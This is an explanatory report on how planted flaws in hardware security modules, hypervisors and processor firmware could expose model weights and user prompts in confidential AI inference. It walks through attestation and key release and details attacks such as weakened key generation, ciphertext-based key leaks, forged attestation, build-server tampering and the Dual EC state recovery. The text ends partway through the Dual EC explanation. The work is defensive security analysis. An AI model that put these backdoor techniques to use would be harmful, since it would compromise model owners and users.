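# Vendor-side supply-chain attacks on hardware security modules and hypervisors in confidential AI inference

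## What is confidential inference, and which vendors does it have to trust?

Confidential inference runs an AI model so that readable copies of the user's data, the model's weights (its learned numbers) or both exist only inside protected hardware. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code it is running, which a remote user or model owner can check before sending anything secret. Confidential inference relies on purchased products, and a vendor-side supply-chain attack tampers with one of them at the vendor or on its way to the buyer, making it malicious before anyone installs it. Two of the products at risk are the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses cryptographic keys without revealing them, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into virtual machines and keeps them apart.

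Companies have encrypted stored data and network traffic for years. But while a model processes a prompt, the prompt sits in the machine's memory as plain text, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, and whoever controls the machine can read it. The model's weights are exposed in the same way, because the machine needs their actual values to compute with them. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data are too slow for interactive use, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the step that turns text into tokens. Providers have therefore turned to special hardware. Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production systems of this kind, and the Canadian company Cohere added one to its Model Vault service in September 2026. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with a small group of business customers,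 as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design for a confidential inference system. Pattern Labs is an AI security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The design involves a model owner, a user who supplies the data, and a service provider who runs the machines. Each party wants to keep its secrets from the other two, and the design treats each as a potential attacker on the others.

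### One request, from storage to reply

Before any request arrives, the model owner encrypts the weights, usually with envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first. A key management service (KMS), which releases decryption keys to approved requesters, holds the second key. The encrypted weights can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief who copies them cannot read them without the KMS.

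The provider's host machine next starts a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that can prove what code it runs and whose memory is closed to the rest of the machine, including the core of the operating system. Debugging features are off because they would let an operator pause the program and inspect it. The program in the TEE is a generic loader that fetches a model, decrypts it and runs it. Anyone can inspect the program file, so it cannot contain the model owner's secrets, and the loader has to get the decryption key from outside.

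To get the key, the TEE has to identify itself through attestation. When the TEE starts, the platform computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code it loads. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the code changes. The platform puts the measurement into an attestation document and signs the document with a key whose certificates lead back to the root of trust, the chip and secret key on which all other checks of the machine rest. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers TEEs called Nitro Enclaves, and AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements for them. Three cover the enclave's contents: the whole image, the kernel with its start-up code, and the application. The other three cover the access role of the virtual machine that launched the enclave, that machine's identity, and the certificate used to sign the image. An enclave in debug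 mode gets a document with zeros in place of the hashes, so it cannot use the document to obtain keys.

The loader opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the attestation document along with the encrypted data key. The document includes a public key unique to this TEE. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the reference value, the hash that the model owner expects from the approved program. If they match, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the TEE's public key and sends it back. Every message passes through the provider's host, which can't read any of them. The comparison identifies the program requesting the key, but it doesn't show whether that program, or the hardware that attests to it, is secure.

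Once the loader has the key, it can decrypt the weights. But large models run on accelerators, usually GPUs, which are separate devices, so the weights have to leave the processor again. To protect them, NVIDIA's recent chips give the GPU its own TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that pairs such a GPU with an Intel processor. In this system, the links between the processor and GPU and among GPUs are encrypted, and the GPU produces a separate attestation report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of attestations has been verified.

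The user sends the prompt last. In the stricter version, the user's software obtains the attestation document, checks it, and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The model computes its answer on the accelerator, and the TEE encrypts the answer before it leaves. In the looser version, the provider decrypts the prompt before forwarding it to the TEE, which can still protect the weights but requires the user to trust the provider. Some services add a public record. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes logs that keep attestations over time, so that an auditor can later check which code ran on a given day.

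### The purchased components

The KMS controls who gets the weights, so where it runs and what it runs on matter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run it. A cloud provider's built-in KMS is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit one access policy and decrypt the model. Running the KMS on the model owner's own machine removes that risk, but the owner must then protect the keys and check attestation documents correctly, which are both hard engineering jobs. Running it inside the TEE itself means the key never leaves protected memory, but some TEEs have no permanent storage for it.

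A KMS often relies on an HSM. The KMS handles requests and policies, while the HSM holds the master keys and performs the operations that use them. Few operators build their own HSM, and the same is true of most of the other parts the walk-through depended on.

| Component | Usual source | What the system relies on it to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor and its security firmware (the low-level software stored in the chip) | AMD or Intel | Encrypt the TEE's memory, keep the memory keys away from all other software, measure the loaded code, sign the attestation |
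| Hypervisor | The cloud provider, a software vendor or an open-source project | Allocate memory and processor time; on some platforms, also keep the TEE closed and issue its attestation document |
| HSM | A specialist manufacturer, or the cloud provider as a service | Generate unpredictable keys, never reveal them, use them only for authorised requests |
| Accelerator | NVIDIA or another chip maker | Hold decrypted weights and prompts in private memory, switch off debugging, attest its own state |
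| Management controller | The server manufacturer | Run only genuine firmware and stay out of the main processor's memory |

One easily overlooked component is the management controller, a small computer on the server's main board that runs its own firmware and lets staff manage the machine remotely. AWS designs its servers on the assumption that this component needs checking. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a security chip that sits between the management controller and the main processor and holds both in reset at start-up. The chip lets them run only after the Nitro Controller, another AWS-designed device, has verified their firmware.

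Who counts as a vendor depends on the customer. AWS designs its Nitro hardware through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs and writes its own hypervisor, but many of its servers use Intel or AMD processors and some use other companies' GPUs. To a model owner who rents these machines, AWS is the vendor of the hypervisor. When a cloud provider makes more of its own parts, fewer companies could ship something malicious, but customers have to trust the provider more.

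NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference design for confidential AI, divides the same trust by role. The design relies on the platform operator to launch the service correctly and keep it available, without giving the operator access to the model keys or decrypted memory. A separate key-release authority holds the reference values and configures the KMS and HSM. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a compromised administrator at that authority, physical attacks, or side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar signals). NVIDIA does not list a malicious HSM, but one would occupy the same position in the system as the compromised administrator.

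### Where the hypervisor stands

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Some platforms include the hypervisor in it and others don't, and the damage a malicious hypervisor could do also varies by platform.

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP, which turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE, removes that access. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain the mechanism in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a key for each virtual machine and loads it directly into the memory controller, which encrypts data before it reaches the memory chips. The hypervisor never holds the key. It still chooses which physical memory each virtual machine gets, and could try to replace a page with an old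 copy or swap two pages, so the hardware checks memory accesses against a table of page ownership. A hostile hypervisor can still deny the virtual machine resources or shut it down, but by design it cannot read the machine's contents or change them unnoticed.

The remaining trusted computing base consists of the processor chip, the code in the virtual machine, and AMD as a company. The customer has to trust that AMD put no backdoor into the silicon during manufacturing, that it guards its root keys, and that the Secure Processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". The customer also relies on whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. This is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, so the design trusts the company not to tamper with the hardware even though it doesn't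 trust the company's hypervisor. Intel's equivalent, TDX, sets the same trust boundary, and the hypervisor can neither read nor alter the protected virtual machine.

AWS Nitro Enclaves require customers to trust the hypervisor. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the Nitro Hypervisor is the root-of-trust component for attestation; it has the enclave's measurements and produces the attestation document. The same hypervisor technology isolates the enclave's processor cores and memory, according to AWS's overview of the Nitro System. None of the six measurements in the document is a hash of the hypervisor. AWS deliberately keeps the hypervisor small, with no network stack, general-purpose file system or interactive shell, and the Nitro Controller loads a signed, known-good copy of it when the server starts. These are serious precautions against accidental flaws and outside intruders,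 but they do much less against a hypervisor that was malicious when AWS signed it, because the signature would be genuine.

So a malicious hypervisor needs a further weakness in the processor, its firmware or the protected software to read a prompt under SEV-SNP or TDX, but under Nitro Enclaves its existing access is enough.

The design in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a companion post to the 2025 paper, also depends on the hypervisor, which isolates the virtual machine where the trusted loader runs. Anthropic wrote that it would for the time being rely on its compute providers for the security of the hypervisor and the data centre, because methods for sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an accelerator were not yet well established. The Intel and NVIDIA pairing described above addresses that gap but adds another dependency. Thiergart, Tzfati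 and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for data centres that must resist nation-states, point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the processor's TEE. A flaw deliberately planted and hidden in the processor could therefore expose what is on the GPU as well.

### The threat as stated in June 2025

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. They sort the remaining risks into two groups. Systemic risks are inherent in the confidential-computing components the system relies on. For example, a processor's memory isolation might leak, or a hypervisor bug might let an attacker forge attestation signatures. Introduced risks come from the people who assemble the system, who might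 write a KMS policy that accepts requests from outside the TEE or leave a way to run the enclave in debug mode.

The paper classes vendor-side supply-chain attacks as a systemic risk. It warns that third-party components, such as "hardware secure modules and hypervisors", may contain malicious functionality when the vendor delivers them. It says an attacker could manipulate source code in the vendor's repository, or replace or tamper with hardware before it arrives at the data centre and goes into service. The 32-page document covers these attacks in one short paragraph and one bullet point. The bullet point refers back to the flaws already listed for enclaves and accelerators and adds that "in this case, the flaws are planted".

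The paper describes its list as an overview of major threats, not a full security review, so the brevity of its vendor paragraph is not much evidence that its authors think the danger is small. For the enclave program, which the parties can inspect, the paper offers three ways to confirm that the finished program matches its source code, including independent builds that everyone can compare. The vendor paragraph offers no equivalent checks. For systemic risks in general, the paper recommends watching for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and known attacks, installing patches promptly, and, for the most sensitive models, employing experts to search for unknown flaws. Watching and patching work well for accidental flaws, but a planted flaw may be known only to those behind it, and the patch would come from the vendor whose code or build system the attacker may still control.

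### Which attackers this concerns

Few attackers could get into a chip maker's production or a hypervisor vendor's source code unnoticed. The usual scale for describing which attackers a system should withstand comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. It defines five security levels by the operations a system at each level could stop.

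| Level | Operations it should stop | Typical attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
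| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies and the top cyber-capable nations, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The most capable nation-states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

States enter at the top two levels because of how RAND built the scale. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, had experts rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, and placed every defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for attackers below SL4 but feasible for those at SL4 or SL5. States also have a motive. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to be those close to automating AI research, which rival governments would want to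 steal or deny to others. They describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published work, spending years and up to $1 billion on an operation, and they list supply-chain compromise among its methods.

RAND's requirements for suppliers also get stricter at higher security levels. RAND first calls for confidential computing at SL4, where software assurances and general-purpose hardware are no longer enough at critical points and the hardware in use must pass a source-code audit. SL5 adds strong limits on who may supply hardware and software, for example only the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source. RAND therefore tells AI companies to adopt confidential computing at the same level at which their attackers may be able to compromise the vendors that supply it.

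RAND built the scale for the theft of weights, so it does not grade the protection of users' prompts. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts it to research secrets. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the task force behind the draft standard is aiming to reach it in 2028 or 2029. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation.

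## What could a planted flaw in an HSM or a hypervisor do?

An HSM generates the master key, uses it to encrypt and decrypt the data keys that protect the weights, and in some designs also checks attestation documents before it releases anything. A planted flaw could compromise any of these functions while the device still returned correct results to its owner. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) assumes that a malicious chip inside an HSM can leak every secret it stores, corrupt any cryptographic function it runs, work together with other malicious chips, and emit data by radio, sound or light. The chip can also stop working, which would lock the model owner out of the weights. The paper assumes that tests after manufacture cannot tell such a chip from a sound one.

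HSMs usually sit on closely monitored networks, so a flaw that opened its own outside connection would risk discovery. A careful attacker would do better with a flaw that works through the HSM's ordinary output.

### Keys that only the attacker can predict

An HSM makes a key from random bits. If a planted flaw lets an attacker guess those bits, the attacker can recreate the key without contacting the HSM again. The attacker still needs copies of the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but these are often kept in ordinary cloud storage, and the master key is enough to decrypt both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of thieves who copy encrypted weights and keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them. A predictable master key would let such thieves decrypt the weights immediately.

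Users' prompts are usually safer from this flaw, because in the stricter kind of service the HSM plays no part in encrypting them. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which the user's software encrypts data through a KMS, which decrypts it only for the attested TEE. An attacker who could predict the KMS's keys and had recorded the traffic would get the prompts too.

Suppose a model owner orders an HSM that makes 256-bit keys. A sound device generates one of 2^256 possible keys. A malicious one draws only 40 random bits, pads them with constants, and encrypts the result into a 256-bit key, using a built-in cipher key that the attacker knows. A good cipher's output looks random even when inputs differ by a single bit, so statistical tests, which look for patterns such as a surplus of ones, don't detect the flaw.

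Yet the device can produce only 2^40 different keys, about 1.1 trillion. The attacker runs each 40-bit candidate through the same cipher and tries the resulting key on the stolen data key. Modern encryption formats include an authentication tag, a checksum that in practice only the right key will match, so the attacker can recognise the correct guess. At a billion guesses a second, the whole search takes about 18 minutes, and on average the attacker finds the key in half that time. Searching all 2^256 keys at the same speed would take more than 10^60 years.

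Becker (2013) showed how a flaw of this kind could be planted in a real design, the random number generator of Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator holds two 128-bit values and passes them through the cipher AES. Becker's modification fixes one value completely and all but n bits of the other, so the output depends on only n random bits. With n set to 32, the output still passed the random-number tests from NIST, the US standards agency. It also passed the generator's built-in self-test, according to the researchers' paper as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. Becker demonstrated the modification on the design and did not report finding it in chips that Intel had sold.

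Repeated keys can reveal the flaw in such a device. If a device can produce N different keys, the chance of at least one repeat among m generated keys is about 1 − e^(−m²/2N). This chance passes one half when m reaches about 1.18 times the square root of N, which is about 1.2 million keys for the 40-bit device. After 100,000 keys the chance is still below half a percent, and after 3 million it is 98%. Even if an HSM does not export its keys, the owner can have each key encrypt the same fixed block and look for identical results. A smaller N makes the attacker's search faster but also makes repeats more likely.

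| Secret bits behind each key | Time to try them all at a billion a second | Keys after which a repeat becomes likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 4 seconds | 77,000 |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 1.2 million |
| 48 | 3.3 days | 20 million |
| 56 | 2.3 years | 320 million |

A state could run the search in the last row, since a thousand machines working at this speed would finish it in about 20 hours. A model owner needs just a handful of master keys and would see a repeated key only after deliberately generating a huge number of them.

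The repeat test also fails completely if the device computes each key from its serial number, a running count and a secret that the attacker knows. No two keys match, and the attacker can calculate them all without a search. *APQKE-DR* (2026), an analysis of an encrypted communication channel, includes an experiment in which the attacker controlled the bytes returned by the software's random number function. The first eight bytes of the resulting keys were different in all 2,000 runs, but the attacker could still recover the keys with overwhelming probability. Seeding the system from a separate security chip made no difference, because the subverted function came after the seed and ignored it. Two thousand distinct outputs are weak evidence of good randomness anyway, since a repeat would be likely in a sample of that size only if the generator had about 21 secret bits or fewer.

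### Secrets hidden in normal-looking output

An HSM can leak its keys even if its random number generator is sound. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how the maker of a sealed cryptographic device could extract its users' secrets without causing decryption failures that would prompt an investigation. They called the subject kleptography. In their scheme, the device contains the attacker's public key and uses it to encrypt the secrets it leaks. Someone who takes the device apart can find the public key but can't read the leaks without the matching private key. Dual EC, a standardised random number generator, had constants that could conceal a similar trapdoor.

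*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) precisely defines algorithm-substitution attacks on symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. In such an attack, someone replaces the encryption algorithm E with a subverted algorithm E′. Both take the user's key K and a message and return a ciphertext, but E′ also uses a key S that the attacker has built in.

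They define undetectability through a game. A hidden coin flip decides whether a tester gets ciphertexts from E or from E′, and the tester has to guess which algorithm is running. The tester chooses the messages and may know the users' keys, but doesn't know S. The tester's advantage is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct guess, so it is 0 for blind guessing and 1 if the tester is always right. E′ is undetectable if every practical test has an advantage close to 0. In a second game, which measures protection against surveillance, the player knows S but not the users' keys. An encryption scheme is secure if the player can't tell E from any E′ whose ciphertexts still decrypt correctly.

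Bellare and colleagues showed that many common schemes allow an E′ that is undetectable but reveals K to the attacker. Their simplest attack uses the initialisation vector (IV), a random value that many schemes draw for each message and send unencrypted. E′ replaces the first IV with K encrypted under S. The result looks random to anyone without S, but the attacker can decrypt it to recover K and read every message sent under that key. For a 128-bit IV, a detection test covering a million users' keys would have an advantage of at most about 3 × 10^−27, unless it could break the cipher that disguises the leak.

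A weakness of that version is that E′ sends the same IV again after a restart. A second version avoids this by building each IV from one randomly chosen bit of K, the bit's position and some random filler, all encrypted under S. The attacker needs about k ln k ciphertexts to collect all k bits, or about 620 for a 128-bit key and 1,420 for a 256-bit key.

The most general attack also works on schemes that hide the IV. For each message, E′ chooses its random value so that a secret function of the ciphertext, computed with S, equals the next bit of K. About half of all random values meet this condition. After 256 ciphertexts, the attacker has a whole 256-bit key, whatever the messages were.

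The proof that this attack is undetectable holds only if the scheme uses random values and carries no memory from one message to the next. Different random values must produce different ciphertexts, or at least each ciphertext must arise from the same number of random values. About seven bits of randomness are enough, and typical schemes use 96 to 128. E′ must also have fresh randomness each time it runs. The proof covers only tests of outputs, so someone who inspects the code or circuit might still find the change. Bellare and colleagues note that hardware makes such attacks easier, because protections against tampering also keep inspectors out. They had no evidence that any agency was using the technique.

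In confidential inference, the ciphertexts would be the data keys that the HSM encrypts under its master key. An attacker who can read the storage bucket may find them next to the encrypted weights. If the HSM implements the first IV attack, one encrypted data key from the right moment reveals the master key. The general attack needs 256 encrypted data keys, so it would work best against a KMS that protects many models or customers with one key. As with predictable keys, the attacker would gain the weights, and user data too if the same KMS protects prompts. But the attacker has to see the HSM's output, whereas a predictable master key could be worked out from a single stolen data key.

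### Designs that leave less room for hidden data

These attacks all exploit the freedom to choose random values, so Bellare and colleagues proposed encryption without that freedom. A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for a given key, message, accompanying data and state of the receiver, at most one ciphertext will decrypt to that message. A subverted algorithm can then produce only the correct ciphertext or one that fails to decrypt correctly. Bellare and colleagues proved that if the subverted algorithm's ciphertexts always decrypt correctly, the player in the surveillance game has an advantage of exactly zero. Being deterministic is necessary for unique ciphertexts but not sufficient, because a receiver might accept other ciphertexts that an honest sender would never produce. A practical way to get unique ciphertexts is to use a standard scheme such as GCM with a counter in place of a random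 value, and have the receiver keep count too.

That proof depends on the word "always". An E′ could work correctly except when the message equals one secret 128-bit value, the trigger, in which case it adds the user's key to the ciphertext. Someone who knows the trigger and can get the device to encrypt it receives the key. A tester who tries q messages has a chance of about q in 2^128 of hitting the trigger, so tests before installation can't rule out the attack. It works against any encryption scheme, deterministic or not. An auditor who records messages and ciphertexts and later checks them with the users' keys could detect the leak, but only after the attacker has used it.

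Unique ciphertexts also don't help if the key is predictable, because an attacker who knows the key can decrypt even correctly encrypted data. Bellare and colleagues exclude leaks through timing, such as small delays between blocks, and through other parts of a protocol. An attacker could also combine algorithm substitution with key theft. Colombo and Vizár (2025) study the two together in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, and point out that earlier results treated them separately.

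Checking an HSM's output is also difficult because the checker needs the key to recompute each ciphertext, and the HSM is meant to keep that key inside it. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem for login tokens, small USB devices that prove a user's identity to websites. The user's browser and the token generate the master key pair together, but only the token learns the secret key. The browser gets the public key and can verify that the pair contains proper randomness. The token then derives a separate key pair for each website, which the browser checks against the master public key. The browser and token also produce each signature jointly, so that the token can't hide data in the signature's random part.

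An attacker would have to compromise both the token and the user's computer to get the keys. Each login takes the token 57 milliseconds to process, compared with 23 for an ordinary token, and websites need no changes. This design doesn't close timing channels either. HSMs that sign or generate key pairs could use similar methods, but a KMS master key is often symmetric, so it has no public key for an outside checker to use.

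Mavroudis and colleagues instead divided the secret among chips from different suppliers. Each chip in a group picks its own share of a private key and computes a matching public value. The chips exchange hashes of these values before revealing them, so a malicious chip can't choose its share after seeing the other chips' public values. The group's public key combines all the public values, and no chip ever holds the full private key. If even one chip in the group is honest, the others can't reconstruct the private key. Their prototype HSM, Myst, used 120 tamper-resistant chips and reportedly added less than 1% overhead to decryption and signing.

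If each of k chips has the same independent probability p of being compromised, the group is secure with probability 1 − p^k. Three chips with a 10% risk each would give 99.9%. But three chips from one factory may not be independent, because they could share a single planted flaw. Myst also relies on an honest operator to choose the chips and on software for them that is free of malicious code. It protects keys from extraction, but a compromised computer with permission to use Myst can still misuse them by sending decryption requests.

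### A key-release check that accepts a false attestation

In designs where the HSM checks the TEE's attestation document, a planted flaw could make the HSM accept a forged signature, or skip the comparison with the reference value whenever a trigger appears in the request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a faulty signature check could let an attacker swap in a malicious program and still pass attestation.

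The attacker sends the KMS a false document containing the attacker's own public key. The HSM returns the data key encrypted so that only the attacker can decrypt it. An attacker who also has a copy of the encrypted weights can then decrypt them. Unlike a predictable key, this flaw requires the attacker to reach the KMS, which for a cloud service usually takes stolen credentials or a foothold on the provider's host.

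To get user data as well, the attacker could run a malicious loader in place of the approved one. The flawed HSM would give this loader the weights, and the loader could answer prompts normally while copying the prompts. The flaw affects only the HSM's check of the attestation document, so users whose own software checks the document would notice the malicious loader, but users who leave that check to the provider would not. If the KMS also holds keys for prompts, it would release those to the loader too.

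A subtler version of the flaw would make the HSM keep accepting an old reference value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if nobody removes a retired program's access to the KMS, an attacker could run that program and use a known security hole in it to obtain current keys. An HSM that still accepted the program after its access was removed would allow the same attack, and investigators could easily mistake the planted flaw for an administrator's oversight.

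This attack leaves more traces than the other two because someone has to request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline until the service needs it. Logging helps most if a separate system keeps the log, since a malicious HSM could falsify its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that RAND's top two security levels effectively require the key to be generated and kept inside the TEE. The HSM then no longer controls the key's release, but the owner depends on the processor to generate random numbers and keep the key secret.

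### A malicious hypervisor on platforms that trust it

On AWS Nitro Enclaves and similar platforms, a planted flaw in the hypervisor could break the enclave's isolation or forge its attestation.

If a planted flaw breaks isolation, the attacker can read the weights, prompts and answers from the enclave's memory, where they are already decrypted, and doesn't need to break the encryption or steal the stored weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list two ways a hypervisor flaw could do this. It could let code in a virtual machine escape to the host, or let it reach another virtual machine on the same host. An attacker might therefore rent an ordinary virtual machine and trigger the flaw from it. The attacker would have to get onto the same physical machine as the target and then move the data out unnoticed, which is harder for a very large model than for prompts and answers, because they are much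 smaller.

Sometimes the hypervisor also controls access to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe systems in which the accelerator has no TEE of its own, and the processor or hypervisor ensures that only the protected program can reach it. Data then crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. They call this "not airtight" even when no component is malicious, and a malicious hypervisor that controls access could copy weights and prompts as they pass.

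Forged attestation lets the attacker obtain the data key without sharing a machine with the real service. The attacker runs their own program on any machine with the flawed hypervisor, which issues a validly signed document listing the approved program's measurements alongside the attacker's public key. An uncompromised KMS with an uncompromised HSM would accept this document and release the data key. The attacker still needs access to the KMS and copies of the encrypted data key and weights. The forgery would also deceive users who check attestation themselves, so a malicious service could collect their prompts. If the planted flaw instead leaked the hypervisor's signing key, the attacker could produce such documents anywhere, without using the flawed machine again.

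### Planting the flaw below the hypervisor

On platforms such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which treat the hypervisor as hostile, a malicious hypervisor gains much less. Asad and colleagues write that under SEV-SNP the hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine, interrupt it at chosen moments, and control the devices it uses. The hypervisor can also time the virtual machine's operations and look for traces in caches and other shared parts of the processor, which sometimes reveals secrets. On older chips, the hypervisor could infer data from repeated patterns in the encrypted memory, but newer chips can hide that memory from it.

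To read everything, including both weights and user data, an attacker would have to plant the flaw in the processor or its firmware. If a planted flaw in the AMD Secure Processor cut the randomness of a virtual machine's memory key to 40 bits, the attacker could find the key with the short search described above. Much of the machine's memory holds standard operating-system code, which would help the attacker recognise the right key. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted memory. A hostile hypervisor could supply one on chips that don't hide the encrypted memory from it, but on newer chips the attacker would probably need a physical tap on the memory.

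The Secure Processor also signs attestation reports with the ECDSA signature method. Dauterman and colleagues warn that a malicious device can hide pieces of its secret key in the random part of an ECDSA signature, which is why they built the joint signing procedure for login tokens. Such a flaw in the Secure Processor could leak the attestation key through ordinary reports. The attacker could then forge reports in that chip's name and obtain weights from any KMS that accepted the chip. Accidental flaws have already made similar forgery possible on first-generation SEV-SNP chips, where, according to Asad and colleagues, researchers chained several firmware vulnerabilities to extract the secret from which the attestation keys derive.

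Accelerator firmware is another place to plant a flaw, because the accelerator holds the decrypted weights and prompts while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways the accelerator's protections could fail. The processor might be able to read the accelerator's private memory, debugging features might turn back on, or an attacker might load an extra program onto the accelerator and read the memory from inside. In each case the attacker would also need to run code on the host, which a hostile hypervisor would let them do.

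## How could an attacker alter a vendor's source code or build?

An attacker who can change hypervisor or HSM firmware code at the vendor doesn't need access to customers' machines, because the vendor signs the altered version and delivers it to every customer. In 2012 an attacker altered the firewall software of the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, which shipped the altered version for more than three years.

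### From a code change to a signed product

Developers keep source code in a repository, which records every change, or commit, with its author and date. An attacker can add a commit by stealing a developer's account, by breaking into the repository's server, or by joining the project and earning the other developers' trust. A malicious commit stays in the history as evidence, and anyone who can read the repository might notice it. That includes outsiders if the hypervisor is open source, but only the vendor's staff and any auditors they let in if the product is closed, as most HSM firmware is.

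Another developer usually reviews the commit, and automated tests run on it. If the reviewer knowingly approves a planted flaw, the only evidence is the approval, which looks the same as a careless one. The tests may also miss the flaw. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how major open-source projects fuzz each commit for about ten minutes, feeding the program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. A hard-coded password causes neither, so this fuzzing would not detect it.

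A build server compiles the source code into the program that customers run. Malware on this server can change the code during compilation without altering the repository, so people who review the source will find nothing. The evidence is in the compiled program and on the server. Comparing independent builds could expose the change, but only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes.

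Next the vendor signs the program with a private key, and customers' devices check the signature before installing it. Code altered before signing passes this check. An attacker who steals the key can sign a separate malicious version without touching the vendor's code. The vendor may then have no trace of the attack except the theft, and a customer could spot the forgery only by comparing it with the file the vendor released.

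The last stage is the download server or update channel. If an attacker replaces a file there, it no longer matches the file that left the build server, and customers who check signatures will notice unless the attacker can also sign the replacement. Kokkonis and colleagues recount that attackers broke into the download servers of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, in 2010 and 2011 and distributed altered versions for several days. In the altered vsFTPd, anyone who entered ":)" as a username got full control of the machine. *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a more recent attack that used a security product's own updates to plant a backdoor on its customers' servers.

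### Dual EC and its secret number

Juniper's NetScreen devices were firewalls that also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections across the internet. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to their operating system, ScreenOS. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed this random number generator, and NIST had made it a federal standard. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from researchers who reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest history.

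Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, and these points can be added together. For a number s and a point P, sP means the sum of s copies of P. Computing sP is fast, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. The notation x(·) means the first of a point's two coordinates, here a 256-bit (32-byte) number.

The generator has two public points, P and Q, and a secret state s₀. To produce output, it computes:

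s₁ = x(s₀P), r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P), r₂ = x(s₂Q)

In ScreenOS, each output has 32 bytes. The first 30 are the last 30 bytes of r₁, and the other two come from r₂. The generator keeps s₂ as its new state.

Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. If that person could see the whole point s₁Q, they could multiply it by d:

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's new state, from which the attacker can calculate every later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack in 2007.

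The output omits only two of r₁'s 32 bytes, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possible values of r₁. The attacker discards about half of them because they are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. Each remaining value is the x-coordinate of two points, R and −R. The attacker can use either, because dR and −dR have the same x-coordinate, so each value gives one possible state, x(dR).

The attacker then computes the output each candidate state would produce and checks it against the two bytes from r₂. A wrong candidate has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, reports that usually only one to three of the roughly 32,768 candidates survive. Every further hidden byte multiplies the work by 256. At 26 visible bytes the attacker has 2^48 candidates, and with fewer visible bytes the attack soon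 becomes impractical.

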